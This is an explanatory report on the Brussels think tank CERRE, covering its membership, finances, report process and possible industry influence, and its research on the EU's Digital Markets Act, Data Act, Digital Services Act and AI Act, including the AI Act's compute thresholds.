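# CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe): funding, research and influence on EU digital and AI rules

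## What CERRE is and how its reports are paid for and written

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) is a Brussels think tank that publishes research and recommendations on how the European Union should regulate digital services, telecoms, energy and transport. Bruno Liebhaberg, a management professor who had advised the European Commission president Jacques Delors, founded it in 2010 as a non-profit association under Belgian law. Its members are companies, regulators, university centres and other institutions. Their contributions pay for the research, and university professors write most of it. Some of the companies are subject to the laws the reports discuss, so critics suspect that their money influences the research.

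Four of those laws come up often in CERRE's digital research. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers, to keep markets open and fair. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle illegal content and the risks their platforms create. The Data Act determines who may use data from connected products and how customers can switch cloud providers. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets duties by level of risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and go into many products.

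### From energy grids to online platforms

None of these laws existed when CERRE began. In *15 years of CERRE*, Liebhaberg (2025) recalled that the aim was "robust" regulation, which then meant rules that mainly served consumers while leaving room for innovation and investment. Liebhaberg expected energy, telecoms and transport to converge, and so wanted one institution to cover all three. Companies and regulators would both be members and would keep the academics in touch with how markets worked.

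Fourteen organisations joined CERRE at the start, according to *From Vision to Impact*, its short history of itself. About ten researchers worked on its first major report, published in November 2011, which assessed the costs and benefits of gas and electricity links between countries. Studies of telecoms and electricity markets followed in 2013, and by 2014 CERRE had more than 40 members.

The turn to digital rules came in 2018, when Liebhaberg became the first chair of the EU Observatory on the Online Platform Economy, a group of experts advising the European Commission. Liebhaberg held the post until 2021, followed by Alexandre de Streel, who directs CERRE's digital research. CERRE's founder and then its leading digital scholar therefore chaired the group while the Commission was proposing the DMA and the DSA and the EU's legislators were negotiating them. CERRE published its first assessment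 of the DMA proposal in January 2021, and its *Bruno Liebhaberg* profile lists the assessment among the founder's publications. Over the same years, CERRE hosted debates with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brad Smith of Microsoft and several European commissioners. By 2025 it had published more than 150 reports.

On 28 May 2026 CERRE adopted a new mission statement, "Shaping evidence-based regulation for resilient democracies." This dropped the words "competitive" and "green", which had still appeared three months earlier in its membership brochure, *Shaping Policy and Regulation for Competitive and Green Democracies* (CERRE, 2026). In *A New Mission Statement for a New Era*, Liebhaberg (2026) explained that European regulation is criticised as too complex and too slow, and that problems such as AI, energy supply and security now overlap. CERRE therefore plans to work more across sectors, look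 further beyond Europe and give policymakers material they can act on quickly. Liebhaberg wants rules to be simpler where necessary, though "not weaker". A year earlier Liebhaberg had named minimal complexity and compliance costs as one goal of CERRE's implementation forums, a project series in which academics, companies and regulators discuss how to apply the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act. Companies would welcome that goal, but it does not commit CERRE to supporting looser duties.

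### Members and governance

National regulators, companies with a stake in CERRE's sectors, universities, and other public or private institutions can all apply for membership, according to CERRE's *A unique European think tank*. CERRE has close to 60 fee-paying members. In its brochure, it offers them off-the-record roundtables and private meals with guests who include ministers and commissioners, so that they can "anticipate shifts in direction early". Members also receive early findings and, on request, briefings on topics of their choice.

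*Think Tanks & NGOs and Big Tech Firms*, compiled by AALEP, an association of public policy advocates in Brussels, lists Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Huawei, Qualcomm and Vodafone as backers of CERRE. The list is undated but probably some years old, since it names Facebook, whose parent company became Meta in October 2021. It is therefore better evidence of who has had ties with CERRE than of who belongs today. CERRE's *Tech, Media, and Telecommunications* page lists Booking.com as a member.

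Regulators' involvement in CERRE is most visible on its board. When William Emery of Northern Ireland's utility regulator stepped down as chairman, CERRE named Clara Poletti, a council member of the Italian energy and water regulator ARERA, as a vice chair. The other vice chair was Pascal Lamy, a former EU trade commissioner and head of the World Trade Organization. Both regulators oversee energy and water rather than digital markets, which reflects CERRE's origins.

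According to CERRE's *Board of Directors* page, the board decides strategy, approves the accounts and the budget, and appoints the Director General and the academic directors, but only advises on the research programme. The board is made up of representatives of member organisations and some independent people. Under CERRE's current policy on transparency and independence, regulators have the same representation and rights as companies and other institutions, which CERRE calls a "unique governance model". This equality does not extend to paying for research, because regulators do not sponsor projects.

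### The money

CERRE's income comes mainly from yearly membership fees and contributions to particular research projects. Fees depend on the member's type and size, and the General Assembly approves the scale each year. The price of sponsoring a project depends on its format and on how many organisations share the cost. In its 2021 policy, CERRE put fees at around 40% of revenue and project funding at around 60%. It also disclosed a €25,000 donation from DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. For 2024, CERRE reports that fees made up 46% of revenue and project funding the rest.

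The totals are available only in the company accounts. Companyweb, a Belgian business data service, gives the main figures in *Informatie over CERRE* and, for earlier years, in *CERRE (ASBL)*.

| Year | Turnover | Profit | Equity at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €1,705,756 | €17,952 | –€81,200 |
| 2020 | €2,032,667 | €3,077 | –€78,123 |
| 2021 | €1,667,266 | €79,555 | €1,432 |
| 2022 | €2,699,500 | €120,218 | €121,650 |
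| 2023 | €2,561,114 | €39,412 | €161,062 |
| 2024 | €2,677,929 | €57,532 | €218,594 |

The 2021 profit matches the one in CERRE's *Rapport du reviseur d'entreprises a l'organe de gestion* (2022), in which the outside auditor found that the accounts gave a true picture of CERRE's finances.

If the 46% applies to the turnover in the table, fees brought in about €1.2 million in 2024 and projects about €1.4 million. Fees would then average about €20,000 across 60 members, though a large company presumably pays much more than a university centre. CERRE's *Impact & Figures* for 2024 lists 19 publications, so project income would average roughly €76,000 per publication. Both averages are crude, especially the second, since project money can also pay for workshops and events.

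The equity column matters more for independence, I'd argue, than either share of revenue.

CERRE has no endowment. Its liabilities exceeded its assets until 2021, and at the end of 2024 its reserves equalled about one month's turnover. It therefore needs members to renew and sponsors to fund its projects every year. Companies pay both membership fees and project sponsorship, so the split between the two does not show how much of the budget comes from industry.

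### The academics

CERRE had the equivalent of 6.7 full-time employees in 2024. Its research comes from a network of about 30 economists, lawyers, engineers and political scientists who hold posts at universities.

A few of them lead the digital work. De Streel, the academic director, is professor of European law at the University of Namur and works on AI law and on competition and regulation in digital markets. He has three co-directors. Marc Bourreau, an economist at Télécom Paris, studies competition policy and telecoms. Jan Krämer, who holds a chair in internet and telecommunications business at the University of Passau, studies how data affects competition between platforms. Sally Broughton Micova, professor of governance and public policy at the University of East Anglia, works on freedom of expression and the harms that platforms and AI can cause in society. The research fellows include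 Pierre Larouche of the University of Montréal, who specialises in competition law and civil liability, and Daniel Schnurr, who holds a chair in machine learning at the University of Regensburg and works on data sharing and AI regulation.

Zach Meyers, the research director, is a staff member who manages cross-sector projects. He was a competition and regulatory lawyer for more than ten years, then worked at another think tank from 2021 to 2025, according to the Centre for European Reform's *Zach Meyers* profile.

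These authors hold university posts, so their careers do not depend on CERRE. Several also have other ties, which CERRE discloses in their profiles. Krämer has consulted for leading telecoms and internet firms, the German economics ministry and the Commission. Richard Feasey, a senior adviser who presents some of the DMA work, ran public policy at Vodafone from 2001 to 2013 and now chairs inquiries at the UK's competition authority. Winston Maxwell, a fellow who works on AI regulation, sits on the data and AI ethics council of the telecoms company Orange. Since October 2021 CERRE has required its academics to declare conflicts of interest, and reports carry a disclosure statement when necessary.

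### How a report gets made

Each report starts as a project in CERRE's yearly work programme. Members can propose projects and comment on the scope of others, and according to CERRE's *FAQs* they have "a central role" in shaping the programme alongside the academics. CERRE's management team then adopts the programme, but the academic leadership and the Director General have the final say on each project's scope. Members probably have the most influence while the programme is being shaped, because a question left out of it gets no report, however independent the professors are. Funding narrows the choice further, since a proposal without a sponsor has to draw on fees or donations.

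The members that sponsor the project then sit on its steering committee, which regulators can join without paying. The committee has no vote on the findings, but its members attend workshops, comment on the project's direction, and supply data and case studies. Supplying this material gives companies some influence, because they often have information about their own services that a professor cannot get elsewhere.

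CERRE relies on the committee's mixed membership to stop any one sponsor from dominating. Its best example is a report on linking the electricity and gas systems, which Liebhaberg described in CERRE's *Impact & Figures* for 2021. The committee included national regulators as well as gas and electricity companies. He said that they held "very diverging views" and that the report still made firm recommendations. This is the chairman's own account, and it concerns a case where the sponsors disagreed. A mixed committee offers less protection when all the companies want the same thing.

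The academics write the draft, and the sponsors may review it before publication. Under the policy, the authors must consider every comment but may reject any of them. CERRE also requires all communication between academics and sponsors to go through its staff, so that a company cannot pressure an author in private. However, the brochure CERRE uses to recruit members says that a seat on a steering committee lets them "engage directly with the academic authors". The two statements conflict as written, though the rule may cover only written comments and the brochure may refer to workshops with staff in the room.

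Every publication also goes through peer review by a senior academic, who assesses the method, analysis and recommendations. The 2021 policy specified that this reviewer came "from the CERRE community". The current version omits those words but doesn't require an outside reviewer. A colleague in the same network can catch errors, but this is a weaker check than review by an outsider chosen by a journal.

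CERRE's brochure and its policy differ on who has the final say over a report. According to the brochure, content and recommendations rest solely with the academic authors. Under the policy, the academic who leads the project, the academic director or co-directors, and the Director General have the final say. This matters because the Director General runs an organisation that depends on sponsors' money. CERRE currently lists a company, B.LIEBHABERG S.A., as Director General, represented by Liebhaberg, the founder and executive chairman. He therefore has a formal part in deciding what a report contains, although sponsors have none.

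The finished report's colophon, or page of publication details, lists the organisations that supported the project and sat on its steering committee. Being listed does not always mean that an organisation paid, since a regulator may have taken part for free. CERRE then offers committee members speaking slots at the public launch, where companies that commented privately on the draft can respond to the published report in front of policymakers.

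## Reports on competition: the Digital Markets Act, data sharing and AI markets

CERRE worked on the DMA from January 2021, when it assessed the proposal, to the Commission's first review of the law in April 2026, so the DMA is a good case for comparing what CERRE's academics recommended with what the EU did. CERRE has also published work on access to data and on competition in AI, where the main dispute is how far rules like the DMA should reach.

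### How the DMA works

The DMA binds only companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only for the services named in the designation. These "core platform services" include search engines, app stores, browsers, social networks and operating systems. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) for 23 services, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

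A gatekeeper has six months from designation to meet the duties in Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the DMA. For example, it may not combine a user's personal data across its services without consent, and it must let phone users remove pre-installed apps. These duties apply without proof that the conduct harms competition, which an authority would have to show when acting against a dominant company under ordinary competition law. This should make enforcement faster, but it risks banning some harmless conduct.

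Every year gatekeepers publish reports on how they comply with the Digital Markets Act and discuss them with other companies at public workshops. The Commission mostly negotiates, but it can also specify what a gatekeeper must do. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach, or 20% for a repeated one. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, according to Digital Watch's *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report*. Its investigations of Alphabet, opened in March 2024, were still open two years later.

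### Measuring whether a duty has an effect

CERRE's early papers dealt with the design of the law. *Making the Digital Markets Act more resilient and effective* (De Streel, Feasey and colleagues, 2021) followed up the January assessment with recommendations while EU legislators were still negotiating the text. Once the law was in force, CERRE turned to the question of how to tell whether the DMA was working, and it has kept returning to it. A gatekeeper can follow every rule and change little, because users stay with what they know. Market shares can also move for reasons unrelated to the law.

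*DMA Output Indicators* (Feasey and de Streel, 2023) proposed that all gatekeepers report a common set of figures on how users and businesses respond to their compliance measures. These "output indicators" differ from descriptions of the measures themselves, such as a new consent screen, and from data on prices and market shares, which reflect the conduct of many companies at once.

The final version, CERRE's *DMA Output Indicators* (2024), lists possible indicators for many of the duties. For the ban on combining personal data without consent, in Article 5(2), it suggests three measures:

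- the share of active users whom the gatekeeper asked for consent during the period
- the share of users whose consent it holds at the end of the period
- among the users it asked, the shares who refused and who made no choice

Suppose that in one quarter a gatekeeper asks 20 million of its 100 million users for permission to combine their data. If 9 million agree, 7 million refuse and 4 million ignore the request, the refusal rate is 35% and the non-response rate is 20%. If the company used to combine everyone's data without asking, it must now stop doing so for 11 million of the users it asked, so the duty has had an effect regardless of what happens to the company's market share.

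If the refusal rate falls to 10% after the company redesigns the screen, users may have come to trust the company, or the new design may make refusing harder. The rate alone doesn't show which, so CERRE recommends surveys and experiments alongside it and doesn't treat any percentage as a pass mark. It also asks for a baseline from before the change and for quarterly figures that use the same definitions for every gatekeeper. The Commission's review reports that "a significant share" of users withhold consent but gives no percentage.

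The Commission's reporting template, issued in October 2023, asks for indicators but lets gatekeepers choose them. Feasey, Monti and de Streel (2026), in *Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact*, found that the public versions of the reports used these indicators inconsistently. They attribute this to incentives, since companies on all sides want to influence enforcement and so will not volunteer data that weakens their case. Some gatekeepers also said in interviews that collecting such data was not their responsibility. Feasey, Monti and de Streel therefore urge the Commission to use its existing powers to demand specified data. They also suggest giving independent researchers access, as the DSA already does.

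Existing estimates leave the DMA's costs highly uncertain. In 2020 the Commission estimated gatekeepers' costs at €21.15 million for 15 companies, or about €1.4 million each. A later study for CCIA, a technology industry association, estimated them at €1 billion a year by extrapolating from one gatekeeper's claims. Another study estimated that business users lose between €8.5 billion and €114 billion in revenue.

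### Priorities, evaluation and enforcement

Feasey and colleagues want the Commission to use better data to compare the costs and benefits of each duty for each type of service. The DMA applies one set of duties to very different businesses, so a rule that helps users of one service may do nothing for users of another. For instance, one company told them that nobody wanted to transfer their shopping history to a rival marketplace. If the data confirmed this, the Commission could spend its effort elsewhere. Duties can also work against each other. Opening an app store to competitors makes the phone more attractive, which may discourage anyone from launching a rival phone operating system.

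This approach could favour gatekeepers, because they incur compliance costs immediately and hold the records, while benefits such as new rivals may take years to appear. Feasey and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeepers might inflate their costs to influence the result. They propose excluding money already spent and comparing costs across companies, and they aim to have a working framework by the next review, in 2029. These safeguards help, but an evaluation that measures costs better than benefits would still push the Commission towards dropping useful duties.

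CERRE's proposals on procedure have grown over time. In *DMA@1*, from March 2025, its academics suggested that gatekeepers update their compliance reports continuously instead of once a year. A year later, in *DMA@2*, de Streel, Bourreau and colleagues (2026) called for clearer statements of what compliance requires and for lasting forums for gatekeepers, business users and regulators to work out technical details. They also want closer cooperation among the more than 270 EU and national bodies that oversee digital rules. They suggest that in the longer term the EU might create an independent digital enforcement agency to make decisions more consistent and effective.

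One reason for independent evaluation is that the Commission both proposed and enforces the DMA, so it has reason to judge the law kindly. De Streel (2026), in *Lessons from the European Commission's first DMA Review Report*, compared the Commission's review to students marking their own exams.

Political pressure adds to the case for an independent enforcer. In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, Küsters reports that overall DMA activity rose 18% after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, but formal enforcement decisions fell 37%. There are few formal decisions, so a handful of cases could explain the fall. Still, the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and an agency without that role would have less reason to hold back.

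### What the Commission took up

The Commission's review, published on 28 April 2026, concluded that the DMA had made markets fairer and more open and needed no amendment. De Streel welcomed the decision not to revise the law and wrote that the review reflected many of CERRE's recommendations. The review matches CERRE's proposals only in part.

| CERRE's proposal | The Commission's review |
|---|---|
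| Do not make social networks interoperate | Too early to require it |
| Make gatekeepers report common indicators | Possible changes to reporting templates |
| Build a framework for measuring impact | A "potential framework" for future consideration |
| Have an independent body evaluate the law | No such proposal |
| Make compliance requirements clearer | More guidance and possible procedural changes |
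| Coordinate regulators, perhaps with a new agency later | More coordination, no new agency |

The match looks closest on social networks. The DMA already requires large messaging services to let their users exchange messages with users of rival services, and the question was whether to extend this requirement to social networks. De Streel and colleagues argued against it because many people already use several networks at once, which makes it easier for new ones to enter the market. They also considered social networks more complex and varied than messaging services, and thought the requirement would be expensive and might spread harmful content between platforms.

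The Commission's reasons partly overlapped with CERRE's. Like CERRE, it said the extension would be technically harder than messaging, but it relied on a study by an outside contractor. The study also found limited demand, and the Commission said it needed more experience with the messaging rule. Unlike CERRE, which saw no need for the extension, the Commission left the matter open. The DMA required the Commission to examine the question in its review. CERRE released its 2026 papers on 24 February, nine weeks before the review appeared, so they probably came too late to change much.

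CERRE has a stronger claim to have been first on indicators, which it proposed in July 2023. But its own text quotes a draft template in which the Commission already asked for some, so CERRE mainly added the idea of a common, compulsory set, which the Commission has not adopted. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, cites a 2022 proposal for DMA indicators by Jacques Crémer and colleagues alongside CERRE's. The two proposals may not be fully independent, since de Streel and Monti co-wrote a 2023 article on DMA enforcement with Crémer. In *DMA 'choice screens' matter to give consumers genuine choice online*, the consumer group BEUC also asked for gatekeepers to supply regular data on choice screens, which ask users to pick a browser or search engine.

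De Streel overstated the agreement on evaluation. He wrote that the Commission "now intends to develop" a framework for assessing the DMA's impact, but the review lists only a "potential framework" among topics for future consideration. On transparency, the Commission credited calls from companies, civil society and academics in general. CERRE was one of several groups asking for similar things, and the Commission did not take up its most distinctive proposals.

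### When companies should have to share data

The DMA requires gatekeepers to share some data, and many AI developers want these duties extended. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, doubt that most developers need this. Developers have trained large language models mainly on public material, which no company has monopolised. Access to data can be a problem for specialised models, because a single company may hold the only suitable dataset. That company may also have a motive to refuse access. Microsoft, for example, reportedly threatened to cut off customers who used its search index to build rival AI tools.

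The two authors would therefore have an authority decide most cases individually, asking whether the holder is dominant, whether competitors can manage without the data, whether the holder has a legitimate reason to refuse, and whether its terms harm competition. They argue that a general duty to share data would miss companies that hoard data but fall outside the law, and would cover data that rivals could collect themselves. It could also discourage companies from gathering data.

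Case-by-case decisions are slow, however, which is a large part of why the EU passed the DMA. In January 2026 the Commission took this quicker route for one important dataset, opening DMA proceedings to specify how Google must share search data. The case also matters for AI services.

Meyers and Bourreau make an exception for a user's history with a chatbot. An assistant that has learned someone's habits is hard to leave, so they want people to be able to take that history to a competitor. They want the industry to develop the tools for this soon, because a company that later dominated the market would have little reason to cooperate.

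Meyers and Bourreau see the same weaknesses in the Data Act's duties to share data from connected devices. They look more closely at the Act's rules on switching cloud providers. Cloud companies charge "egress fees" when customers move data out. The Act caps switching charges, including these fees, at cost until 12 January 2027, when it bans them.

Meyers and Bourreau support applying the ban, even though Amazon and Microsoft, both large cloud providers, were among their project's backers. Their evidence is mixed. In one economic model they cite, a ban benefits customers only if other switching costs are not too high, and the dominant provider loses more than customers gain. Daniel Schnurr, a CERRE fellow, and Antonio Manganelli argued in 2024 for regulating the fees instead, because a ban could raise other cloud prices and hurt small providers most.

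The Data Act also requires providers to remove technical obstacles, for example through open interfaces. Meyers and Bourreau are more hesitant about this requirement for AI computing. They fear that common standards would hold back new features, and they expect AI developers to plan for switching better than ordinary customers do. But OpenAI, their own example, needed at least 17 months to move to Microsoft's cloud, so even expert customers may be unable to avoid difficulties they foresee.

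### Is competition in AI strong?

Meyers and Bourreau assess the AI sector as a whole favourably, citing thousands of available models, heavy investment and frequent changes in which company leads. Anthropic's Claude 3 beat Google's Gemini on some tests in 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that a little-known entrant could produce major innovations. Many developers also publish models that others can adapt. In computing, specialist providers such as CoreWeave compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI, despite its close ties to Microsoft, agreed to an $11.9 billion deal with CoreWeave.

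The count of thousands of models is weak evidence of competition, because it shows little about how many companies can build the most capable ones. Meyers and Bourreau also treat AI companies' losses as a sign of vigorous competition for new customers. But such large losses favour companies with other profits to draw on, and may drive out the rest.

The report's summary names three risks, and Meyers and Bourreau attach limited remedies to each:

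- **Conduct by individual companies**, such as withholding data or chips. Authorities should investigate complaints on their merits and encourage voluntary data sharing.
- **Structural barriers**, such as technical differences that make it hard to change computing provider. The EU should reduce commercial barriers like egress fees and be careful about imposing technical standards.
- **Regulation** that deters new companies. The EU should apply its laws proportionately and make data centres easier to build.

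They would also watch partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, especially exclusive ones, without blocking them as a rule.

Competition authorities have made a strong case for more concern, and the report itself recounts much of it. In December 2024 the Commission found that Nvidia probably dominated the market for graphics processors in data centres, with over 90% of sales by value. Its share had stayed stable although the market tripled in a year and customers wanted other suppliers, and its profit margins had risen. The Commission also concluded that even the largest cloud companies could not avoid Nvidia by designing their own chips. Meyers and Bourreau reply that new chips and changing technology may erode this position, but this is a forecast, whereas the stable share and rising margins are evidence of how the market had behaved so far.

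The French competition authority worries about the links between markets. A large cloud company can give start-ups free computing credits that smaller providers cannot match, then rely on switching costs to keep them. It may also invest in AI developers, run the marketplace that sells their models and offer its own models there. Together, these practices can protect established companies even if each one is lawful. Authorities also remember acting too late against search engines and social networks. Meyers and Bourreau accept this but think one or two companies are less likely to dominate AI, so they give more weight to the harm of intervening too early.

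Events since then have strengthened the case for concern about how AI services reach users. In July 2025 Meyers and Bourreau said that most of the problems authorities had raised were ones that might arise in the future. By April 2026 the Commission was investigating Meta for barring other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, and had proposed emergency measures to restore their access. It was also investigating Google's use of online content for AI. Under the DMA, it was examining whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and specifying how Google must open Android to other AI services.

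These cases show that a company can face many rivals in developing AI and still control a channel those rivals need. They do not prove that competition in building AI models is weak, and an investigation is not a finding of guilt. The use of competition law against Meta and Google also follows the case-by-case method that Meyers and Bourreau prefer.

### AI agents and the limits of the DMA

A companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as shopping with little supervision, also examines control over channels. In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer (2025) see the more immediate danger as owners of phone operating systems and other established services holding back independent agents. For example, an agent cannot book a trip if the phone or the booking site blocks it. They see a more distant danger that a successful agent will become a gatekeeper itself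 and steer users towards favoured sellers. The University of Passau's *Is the Digital Markets Act Ready for Agentic AI?* announced a related article in an academic journal, so this line of work has also faced review outside CERRE.

Existing DMA duties can help with the immediate danger because they already apply to phone operating systems and app stores. The distant danger is harder to address because the law covers only a closed list of service types. Goehsl (2026) explains in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* that a shopping agent must fit one of these types before the Commission can regulate it. The most likely fit is "virtual assistant", which Bostoen and Krämer had already suggested in a November 2024 paper.

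Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted the DMA to cover AI and cloud services more fully. The Commission chose to work with the existing law. According to its *DMA Review*, generative AI that forms part of a designated service already falls under the DMA, and the Commission will assess whether to designate some stand-alone AI services as virtual assistants. A chatbot outside the designated services has no DMA duties of its own, however many people use it, until the Commission designates it.

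## Reports on risk: the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

CERRE's work on the DSA and the AI Act deals more with harm than with market power. Both laws require companies to assess the risks of their own products, so regulators need a way to judge those assessments.

### Systemic risks on large platforms

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and minors. They must then reduce those risks, though the law does not specify by how much, and pay for an independent audit.

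CERRE has worked on this gap one risk at a time. In November 2024 it proposed benchmarks for how platforms manage terrorist content, and in March 2025 it published proposals on protecting minors. Good benchmarks are hard to set. If a platform removes twice as much terrorist content as the year before, its moderation may have improved, or people may have posted twice as much. To measure harm to children, a platform must first know which users are children, and checking ages means collecting data on adults too.

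### The AI Act's two tracks

The AI Act distinguishes between an AI system, such as a tool that screens job applications, and the trained model inside it. It regulates systems mainly by their use. A system is high-risk if it serves a safety function in certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices (Annex I), or if it is intended for use in a sensitive area such as hiring, education or law enforcement (Annex III). The provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. Before selling it, the provider must show in a "conformity assessment" that the system complies.

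Legislators added the second track after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while they were still negotiating the law. The original proposal was designed for systems with a particular purpose, which general-purpose AI (GPAI) models lack. Most GPAI providers must document their models for the companies that build on them. If a model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

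| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for new GPAI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Commission can now fine a GPAI provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The later high-risk dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026). In that text, the Council says that late technical standards and late preparations by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected. Lexgo's *AI Act Reloaded* notes that a high-risk system on sale before these dates is exempt from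 the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

### Standards, accuracy and the Code of Practice

In February 2025, CERRE published two papers on applying the AI Act, which it summarises in *AI Act Implementation Forum* (2025). Larouche's paper treats the Act as co-regulation, in which the law states principles and companies work out how to apply them in dialogue with public authorities. This lets companies comply in different ways, but it makes standards and codes of practice very important, because they turn broad principles into specific steps. Larouche therefore wants the Commission to assess each proposed standard or code properly before endorsing it. He also expects oversight to split between sectors and calls for stronger coordination across borders.

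Private standards bodies, in which industry is influential, write the standards for high-risk systems. Ojanen, in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, warns that this hands political choices about fairness and safety to people voters cannot hold to account. Careful review by the Commission would partly answer this objection, but it would not give elected legislators a say. Co-regulation has also been slow, and late standards helped delay the duties for high-risk systems by more than a year.

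Schnurr's paper covers two of those duties, transparency and accuracy. Schnurr sorts the information a provider should disclose into what the system can do, what risks it poses and how severe they are, and how far people can interpret its results. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no figure, so Schnurr suggests comparing a system both with human performance and with the best available technology. If doctors detect 90% of tumours and the best system detects 95%, a system that detects 92% would pass the first comparison but fail the second. Schnurr also recommends monitoring systems after release, when errors that testing missed may appear.

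These papers came out five months before the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps providers comply with the AI Act. Larouche's advice therefore concerns how to judge such codes in general. CERRE's later AI Act papers use the July 2025 Code mainly as a source of templates. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) suggests borrowing the Code's examples of monitoring methods for high-risk systems. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) recommends the Code's documentation form as a starting point for what model suppliers should tell their customers. Neither paper evaluates whether the Code's safety commitments are strong enough.

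### Two compute thresholds

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche ask whether the AI Act can keep up with changes in how companies build and sell AI. They judge it by technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technology or technical design over another. They think the Act's definition of an AI system meets this standard because it describes what a system does and leaves open how it works. Their strongest criticism concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

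In its guidelines, the Commission uses a threshold of 10²³ FLOP as an "indicative criterion" for deciding whether a model is a GPAI model. A model above the threshold that can generate language, images or video will usually qualify, but it must also be able to perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines include examples of models that exceed the threshold but do not qualify because their range of output is too narrow.

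The Act itself sets the threshold for presuming systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission, which treats the model as carrying systemic risk unless the provider can show that it lacks the relevant capabilities. Under the Act, providers should succeed in this only "exceptionally". Below the threshold, the extra duties apply only if the Commission designates the model.

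A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. The 6 stands for roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, this gives:

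6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The model's training compute is three quarters of the GPAI threshold and less than 1% of the systemic-risk threshold. Training the same model on 4.4 trillion tokens would put it over the GPAI threshold, although a third more text might change its abilities very little. The Act's preamble suggests a different test, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general-purpose. This model has almost four times that many parameters, so the two official proxies can give different results for it.

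### Small models made from large ones

The thresholds are hardest to apply to distillation, in which a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student" to produce similar results. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the systemic-risk threshold, and then distils it into a small one, the small model is part of the original model's lifecycle under the Commission's guidelines. It therefore stays within the systemic-risk regime.

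That rule does not apply if an outsider distils the same large model. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who uses 7.5 × 10²² FLOP is far below that threshold. The two small models could behave almost identically, yet only the original company would have the extra duties for its version. The Commission chose high thresholds for modifiers and expects few of them to become GPAI providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

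Meyers and colleagues call the outsider's model a potential false negative, meaning a risky model that the threshold misses. It may be risky because it can inherit dangers from its teacher. A false positive would be a model that used a great deal of compute but poses little danger. They think legislators worried mainly about false negatives, since the Act makes it easier to add a model to the systemic-risk class than to remove one. The ease of adding models also weakens their objection, because the Commission can designate a dangerous small model, although finding out about it in time is difficult.

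### Is compute still a useful first filter?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which Meyers and colleagues discuss, makes the best-known case for thresholds. More compute generally produces more capable models, which are likely to be more widely used and can do more harm if people misuse them or the models pursue the wrong goals. Regulators can measure compute early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler therefore use compute to select models for closer examination, and the results determine which safeguards each model needs. They accept that compute would become less useful for this if scale stopped improving performance.

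Meyers and colleagues believe that companies are already relying less on scale alone. They cite distillation, better data, fine-tuning for particular tasks, combinations of small models, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This is weaker evidence against the threshold than it seems, because distillation needs a large teacher model, which the threshold can still cover, and the compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the Act's cumulative total. The examples show that small models can be capable, but not that the largest models are no longer the most capable. Meyers and colleagues themselves expect models to keep growing and to improve as they do.

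According to the AI Act's preamble, the systemic-risk threshold should change with technology, and the Commission can adjust it without new legislation. Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026) does not list a new threshold among the main Omnibus changes.

Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users instead, since the number of people exposed affects the possible harm. They consider this easier to measure and harder to manipulate, and the DSA already uses user numbers. But a provider learns its user numbers only after release, when some harm may already have happened. Nobody can reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download and run privately. A handful of attackers could also do serious damage with a model that few others use. User numbers would work better alongside compute than in place of it. The AI Act already lists them among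 the factors the Commission may consider when designating a model.

In the longer term, Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to assess risks directly, which they think is feasible because few companies build such models. Their position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than their criticism suggests. Both would examine the model itself before deciding how to treat it, though they differ on what should trigger the examination.

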